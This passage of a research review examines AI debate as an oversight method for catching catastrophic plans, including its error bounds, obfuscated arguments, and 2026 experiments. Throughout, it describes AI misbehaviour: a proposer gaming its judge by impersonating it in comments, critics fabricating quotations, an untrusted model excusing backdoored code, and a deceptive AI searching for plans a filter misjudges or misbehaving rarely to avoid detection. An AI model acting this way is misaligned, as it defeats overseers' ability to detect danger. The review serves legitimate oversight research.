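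The published protocol does not produce this behaviour on its own, though. Prover-estimator debate ends with a payoff, so overseers would need a separate rule for when a low payoff counts as "no answer". As the earlier ten-part example showed, the payoff from one debate is weak evidence about a plan. A company could run many debates on each important question, but if it relied on single payoffs, it would sometimes accept an argument when it should have left the question unanswered.

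### Taking the case to high stakes

The third and fourth claims fail when stakes are high. The fourth fails by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause a catastrophe. The third fails because retraining comes too late. An agent that behaved well during training just to avoid being corrected could do irreversible harm the first time it misbehaved.

Buhl and colleagues suggest some ways to repair the case but say they are far from confident in them. One is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any out. Debate would keep the error rate among the candidates at ε, and the agent could generate many candidates to reduce the expected loss further. This would help with the third claim but only partly with the fourth. Much would depend on how the system chose among the candidates. If it took the one with the most convincing safety argument,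 a larger pool would also give it more chances to pick a dangerous action that debate had misjudged as safe.

Another hope is that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A judge may overlook an inefficient way of storing files but notice an order to switch off a power station's cooling. The errors that remain after debate would then be mostly harmless, and a low error rate would be better evidence of safety than it is under the pessimistic assumption.

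*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the sketch's four authors, later gave a reason to doubt this. It argues that when developers train AI on human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive. Both arguments may be right, since judges may catch most severe errors while training removes the recognisable ones and leaves those that look harmless. Obfuscated arguments would be among the errors left, because neither the reviewers nor the critic can find the flaw.

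The sketch may still be valuable if a company uses its carefully confined agent to research how to make later, more dangerous systems safe. Each experiment would be low-stakes, even though the research as a whole would be very important.

But Bowkis and colleagues point out that such a programme has to end with an overall judgement that the next AI is safe enough to deploy. That decision is high-stakes even if the research behind it came from low-stakes runs, because if the judgement is too optimistic, the company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the next system is not plotting against its developers. Together the papers look like strong evidence, but they can all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

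### What an average leaves out

The soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate covers the average error over questions, weighted by how often each question comes up. This average can be low even if debate fails on every catastrophic plan. In the earlier example with 10 catastrophic plans among 10,000, a filter that approved every plan was right 99.9% of the time.

More generally, let π be the share of plans that are catastrophic and *e* the share of all verdicts that are wrong. In the worst case, all the errors are missed catastrophes, and the share of catastrophic plans that the filter misses is

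*e* / π

or all of them if *e* is larger than π. If one plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, overseers who want to miss at most 1% of them need an overall error rate of one in 100,000.

The theory can reach an error rate of one in 100,000, but only under demanding conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The lower the target error rate, the fewer questions may lack a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer. With the earlier stability constant of 4 and two splits, an error rate of one in 100,000 requires such an argument for all but about 3 questions in 100 million. The margin of error η also has to be so small that the factor 1/η² in the bound on the estimator's size is about 10¹⁵.

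Overseers can ease these conditions by choosing different questions. If half the plans in the set they train and test on are dangerous, an overall error rate of 0.5% means they miss at most 1% of the dangerous ones. This is a large improvement, and it takes little effort if people can produce realistic dangerous plans. But the 1% figure applies only to plans like those in the set, and an AI may propose something nobody thought to include.

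The problem is worse if an AI chooses a plan because the filter fails on it. Suppose debate misses only one in 1,000 dangerous plans. An AI that wants to cause harm and can predict the verdicts searches 5,000 such plans for one that will pass. If the failures are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. The filter's error rate on the plan it receives is therefore close to 100%, even though its error rate on a random dangerous plan is still 0.1%.

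An AI could learn to produce plans that a filter misjudges without intending to. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength, learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. A planner trained for long enough against a fixed filter could likewise learn to exploit the filter's mistakes.

A guarantee that covers each claim protects better against a single disaster than a low overall error rate does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic has at least a fixed chance of catching any false claim. The critic makes its random choices after the proposer has committed to an argument, so the proposer cannot search for a plan on which those choices will miss a false claim. The proposer can still search for a plan that people misjudge when they check the small steps, because the protocol treats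 their answers as the truth.

### The detector that other research assumes

Work on high-stakes alignment often assumes that the oversight problem is already solved. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 interview with Filan, Ziegler supposes that developers can judge everything they see in training well enough, but that judging every action in deployment is impractical. The remaining task is to train an AI that almost never takes actions that the catastrophe detector, which some researchers call a catastrophe classifier, would flag as catastrophic.

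Rare misbehavior is hard to catch even with a good detector. Ziegler describes a deceptive AI that cannot tell training from deployment and misbehaves at random, very rarely. If it misbehaves once in a million actions on average, developers who check 100,000 actions have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Over 10 million actions in deployment, it will almost certainly misbehave at least once.

Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make such failures extremely rare in a simple case. A language model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and the "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced a new injury. The team trained a classifier to filter out these sentences, while people looked for examples that would fool it and added them to its training data. Adding these examples made the classifier somewhat better at resisting the kinds of attack used in training,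 but did not measurably improve it on ordinary stories. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledges that the project fell short of its aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

A person can usually see whether a sentence injures a character, so this experiment had a reliable judge from the start. To judge a plan for a power grid or a million lines of code, a person needs help, and debate is one of the main proposals for providing it. But the debate in the safety case sketch is right on average in settings where mistakes do little harm, while high-stakes research needs a detector that works on the worst plans an AI might choose. Solving both halves of Christiano's split under these assumptions would therefore still leave no reliable way to detect a dangerous plan with an obfuscated safety argument.

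ARC asks for less than a perfect detector, though, as described earlier, it does not know how to build even the one it needs.

Even a detector that rarely catches a dangerous plan may be useful for estimating how often an AI would act catastrophically. ARC wants such estimates so that developers can recognise a deceptive AI before they deploy it. Suppose a deceptive AI slips up and proposes a catastrophic plan once in a million tests, and a debate critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the danger. The AI would then set off the detector once in a billion tests, which is far too rare to observe. ARC hopes to estimate such rates from the AI's internal workings instead, but so far its methods have not done better than existing ones.

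False alarms are a serious problem at these rates. ARC notes that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an image classifier label it as almost anything, and that harmless actions might similarly confuse a catastrophe detector. If a harmless AI sets off the detector once in a million tests, one extra alarm per billion tests will not reveal the deceptive AI. If finding the danger is as hard as factoring RSA-2048, the critic has practically no chance of finding it, so there is no signal to estimate.

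ARC hopes to make detectors more robust by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the AI selected for looking harmless. If the AI had chosen a plan to deceive overseers, they could then reject it without finding the flaw in its safety argument, which would avoid the obfuscation problem. The method would have less to detect in the earlier software example, where a search for better performance happened to produce a version that operators could not interrupt, because nobody had selected that version to look safe.

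## What experiments with AI debaters show

In experiments before 2025, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. As Carro and colleagues recount, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when only the debaters could read the text a question was about. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not reliably do better with a debate than on their own. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debaters help judges more after training against copies of themselves.

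The experiments of 2026 come closer to the situation that debate is meant for. In most of them the judge sees the whole answer but is weaker than the debaters, and some train the debaters to win. They mostly test whether debate gives AI systems a better training signal, and none tests catastrophe flagging on plans with obfuscated safety arguments. They could still be relevant to it if a debate produced a long argument with a flaw the critic could not locate, or if the researchers counted missed errors separately from false alarms.

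### Training debaters on mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The only verdicts it received came from a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The usual problem with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is reward hacking, in which the model learns to fool the judge instead of doing the task. The team had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

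In the baseline, the judge evaluated the proposer's solutions without a critic. The proposer soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked each solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the proposer.

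Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic relied on ordinary persuasion. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. When limited to between 50 and 150 words, it pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and quibbled about the problem's wording. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

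Obfuscated arguments were unlikely here because the debaters never split a claim into subclaims and the judge ruled only on the final answer. A critic did not have to find the flaw in a solution, since it could solve the problem itself and report a different result. Under one prompt, a critic that found no mistake was not supposed to call the solution correct, since it might have missed something, but to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. Under another, critics were supposed to confirm correct solutions. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts.

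Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. These critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge. This is the reverse of obfuscation, since the critic could identify the right verdict but could not get the judge to accept it.

The team measured the judge with a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises how well the verdicts match the truth. This number doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes were accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, which matters greatly for a safety filter. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a judge who accepts all the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones scores 0.82, and so does a judge who rejects all the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. If the wrong answers were catastrophic plans, the first judge would have approved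 20 of them and the second would have approved none.

None of the tasks involved a harmful plan. The closest test was a run in which the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer went back to solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and an AI with harmful aims of its own might not give them up so easily.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they would use only the proposer's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal. They therefore do not mind much if the critic lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. The critic's lies would matter more in a catastrophe filter, because it acts on the verdict itself. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry that the word limit may stop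 critics from explaining subtle flaws, which the judge would then miss.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project that trained Qwen debaters on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, even with a much weaker judge. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh language, and in the longer debates it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in the last turn. The judge rejected correct solutions more often as training went on. The proposer still gained by being right, so the debates remained useful for training it, but a filter built from the same debaters would have raised more and more false alarms. Again, the problem was persuasion rather than obfuscation, and the task was mathematics rather than detecting catastrophic plans.

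### How much a stronger critic adds

In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, Kenton and colleagues did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment reported evidence against this conclusion.

The group imitated training by generating many answers and selecting among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each resulting debate. The 28 questions in the main experiment came from programming contests, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in the language Lean.

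The selection method is called best-of-*n*. Rank *N* answers by the judge's score, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best. Draw *n* of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best one drawn. The chance of ending up with the answer of rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 answers, making ten draws instead of one raises the top answer's chance of being selected from 2% to about 18%. A larger *n* favours high-scoring answers more strongly, as longer training would. The critic's selection works the same way but favours the critiques that lower the proposer's score. The group could therefore strengthen either debater separately.

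On the programming questions, solutions selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, although rebuttals lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques had no detectable advantage over using ordinary ones. This result bears on whether the second debater needs training, which matters because training two debaters against each other is expensive.

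The group considers the null result inconclusive. The experiment used few questions, and accuracy on some of them was already near its ceiling. Best-of-*n* may also be too weak to reproduce what happened at Google DeepMind. A proposer trained for thousands of steps can learn a fixed critic's blind spots, while selecting among 50 solutions gives much less opportunity to find them.

Two of the published transcripts are more informative about obfuscation than the averages. In the first, a program had to compute how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree, starting from its centre. The program used a formula that happened to fit the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested a tree with two arms of length one and calculated 6, which matches the formula, and the judge remained 59% confident in the program. In a strong critique, the critic calculated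 4 for the same tree, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since the walker needs one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique was right to reject the program, but its counterexample contained an arithmetic mistake that the judge didn't catch.

In the second transcript, the critic suspected the real flaw, a search method that can skip over the best option. But every test case it worked through came out right, so it could only assert that a failing case must exist. Selecting stronger critiques did not help. Of the debates described here, this one comes closest to the obfuscated arguments problem, although the critic had located the faulty step and lacked only a failing case to demonstrate it. A computer trying small inputs at random would probably have found such a case, but the critic had no computer, and the group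 had switched off its private reasoning to save money.

Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solutions were correct and how often they won. It did not report the judge's missed errors and false alarms separately, and none of the questions concerned a harmful plan.

### Which mistakes a critic prevents

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal did separate the two kinds of error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer answers a question, a critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge rules on whether the answer is right. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. Nobody trains the models. The authors' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and gives the following differences between debate and consultancy, in percentage points:

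| Task | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
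| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Debate clearly helped in five of the eight pairings. In the other three (both pairings with the small Qwen3-4B judge, and gpt-oss on code), the differences could be due to chance.

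In the three successful pairings of the original paper, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about equally often with both. A safety filter that improved in the same way would miss fewer catastrophes and raise about as many false alarms. This is encouraging for catastrophe flagging, but the wrong answers were faulty programs and puzzle solutions, not dangerous plans.

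The gains appeared when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful code pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it. Even good judges relied heavily on the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it classifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The update describes much of this as probable "rubber stamping".

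That reliance is worrying if the critic cannot find the flaw. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, especially on the visual puzzles, and a judge who follows the critic will then approve the answer too. An obfuscated argument for a dangerous plan would work in this way. But nobody checked whether the flaws the critics missed were hard to find or the critics had been careless.

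One of the five successes, on mathematics, is also weaker than it looks. The gpt-oss judge's macro-F1, which weights both verdicts equally, was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposer's answer, with no further defence and no critic. Debate avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defence but did not improve on the judge's score without help.

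The paper states that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to its protocol, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular gaps in computing power. These differences are a good reason not to treat the results as a test of the theory, but they don't show that the protocol is immune, since a critic may fail to find a bug in any format. In the comments on the update, another debate researcher objected that the procedure is more like assisted grading than debate because the critic is free to agree. He argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, where each side tries to win.

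### Training a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate was designed to handle obfuscated arguments, so an experiment that trains models on it should be the most informative. Guan and Hou published the first such experiment in June 2026. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages from the QuALITY benchmark. The main claim in each debate was that a given answer was correct, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

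Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

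Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not guarantee that training will find the honest equilibrium, and they argue that the problem is structural, not just one of scale. Their measurements support a weaker claim, because the smallest prover barely moved from its starting behaviour, which suggests that it failed to learn, not that it learned to cheat. The estimator's training also differed from the theoretical game. The estimator minimised the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), instead of making the payments in the theorem. An estimator that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is.

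The experiment therefore never reached the point where obfuscation could matter. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and did not measure obfuscation. They reported how well the estimator's probabilities matched the truth, but did not separate missed errors from false alarms. The passages also contained no harmful plans.

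### Backdoors and sabotage

An informal experiment described in *When the smarter AI lies better* is the closest to catastrophe flagging. An untrusted model wrote programs with backdoors, and a trusted model tried to identify them. In the debate condition, the untrusted model could defend its code before a judge. In the baseline, the trusted model examined the code alone, with no defence from the untrusted model.

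Debate missed twice as many backdoors as the trusted model alone, catching 41.2% of them compared with 70.6%. Its alarms were right only slightly more often, 50.0% of the time compared with 46.2%. The sample was small, however, because only 73 of the 300 programs ran. The percentages are consistent with as few as 17 backdoors, of which debate would have caught 7 and the trusted model 12.

In the published example, the trusted model pointed to the right line, the untrusted model replied that it might be a harmless shortcut, and the judge accepted the excuse. This was not a case of obfuscation. The cautious default would have blocked the program, because an innocent explanation that might be true does not show that the line is harmless.

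Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that neither leading models nor people working with them reliably found sabotage in nine machine-learning research projects. The test did not involve debate, but it shows that researchers can already build realistic material with known hidden flaws.

### Why these experiments could miss the problem

In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that the oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. As a result, researchers had done too little empirical work on the details of the problem. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to probe the problem.

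Barnes agreed and wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Barnes also thought researchers should ask whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small improvement takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving thought this high standard had set the 2020 experiments apart from some of their successors.

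A rough calculation supports Barnes. At the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), distinguishing 72.6% accuracy from 74.7% requires about 6,900 independent answers in each group. Distinguishing 60% from 95% requires only about 20, so a team that aims for the larger effect can let its judges spend a day on each debate.

Most of the 2026 debates were too short for a long argument. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Liu and colleagues used six speeches per debate and only four detective stories. Their judges were recruited online for short sessions. The accuracy Carro and colleagues reported is far below the 2020 team's target. These studies were designed to examine prior beliefs and rhetorical tricks, and they do that well enough. But an experiment with no room for arguments of hundreds of steps cannot measure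 how often such arguments contain a hidden flaw.

Arguments with a single hidden error arise naturally. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs written by AI, found that models often make just one false claim or one unjustified simplification in a proof. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, which suggests that a critic that is a copy of the proposer might miss the error. The experts who graded the proofs could find these errors, though, so the proofs were not fully obfuscated.

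### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test needs dangerous plans whose flaws the researchers can find but the debaters cannot easily find. The following design uses large software changes like the one with 1,000 parts:

1. An automated search generates thousands of versions of a change and runs each in a sandbox. A simulation records whether the operators can still shut the system down. The researchers keep 300 versions that fail this check and 300 that pass.
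2. For each failing version, the researchers undo parts of the change in groups and rerun the simulation until they know which part, or combination of parts, is responsible. The debaters do not see these results.
3. The debaters argue about whether each version is safe. In one condition the critic starts with no special knowledge. In a second it knows that the version failed but not why. In a third it knows which part is responsible.
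4. Experienced software reviewers judge the debates, with several hours for each. They may approve or block a version, and the researchers count missed dangers and false alarms separately.

As in the earlier software example, the search keeps whatever performs best, so nobody has planted the danger. When a version is safe, the critic must still argue that it is dangerous, and may falsely claim to know of a failure. Without debates about safe versions, judges could learn to believe every critic who says there is a problem somewhere.

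Comparing the conditions would show what goes wrong. If judges block 95% of dangerous versions when the critic knows which part is responsible, but only 40% when it knows just that something is wrong, the difference is due to obfuscation, because the critic doesn't know where the flaw is. If judges block only 60% even when the critic can name the part, then they are easily misled or the danger is hard to explain, and a better search for flaws would not be enough.

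The same software can test whether catastrophes are easier to detect than other errors. The researchers would add a second set of versions with one ordinary fault each, such as a payroll calculation that goes wrong under rare conditions, and have the debaters argue about whether the code is correct. The changes should be as long as those in the dangerous versions, and the faults should be as rare. If debate misses 30% of the ordinary faults and 5% of the dangerous ones, Ngo's expectation is right for this kind of plan. If the rates are similar, asking the narrower question has not helped.

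The length of the software change should also vary, perhaps from 10 parts to 100 and 1,000. With each tenfold increase, a critic who can only guess will find the responsible part one tenth as often, but a critic who understands the software well enough to go straight to the access controls will do almost as well as before.

The debaters need training, because an untrained proposer may never discover how to divide an argument so that the flaw is hard to find. Guan and Hou, whose results suggest training in stages, recommend first making sure that the rulings on the final subclaims are reliable and that the subclaims bear on the main claim, and testing obfuscation only after both debaters have learned to debate. Researchers should also let the trained proposer choose among many dangerous versions of a plan, since an AI trying to get a dangerous plan approved would not choose a version at random.

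*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) offers a metric for comparing debate with other methods, the agent score difference, which measures how much a method favours telling the truth over deception. This single score is a useful summary, but it can't replace the count of missed dangers, for the same reason that the Matthews coefficient can't. Several judges could vote on each version, preferably without conferring, because Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer.

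If debate caught all 300 dangerous versions, the researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangers like these. With 28 versions, the number of questions in Arcadia Alignment's main experiment, a perfect result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 versions, which human judges could hardly get through at several hours per debate. AI judges could handle that many, but they would first have to match the human verdicts on the smaller set.

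The researchers should run debates in which the critic can request a few sandbox tests, choosing them without knowing the answer. This would measure how much of the problem disappears, as Ngo expects it to, once debaters can check predictions. It would not cover dangers that no simulation reveals, such as a slow shift of authority within a company, because the researchers themselves would not know which plans to count as catastrophic in those cases.
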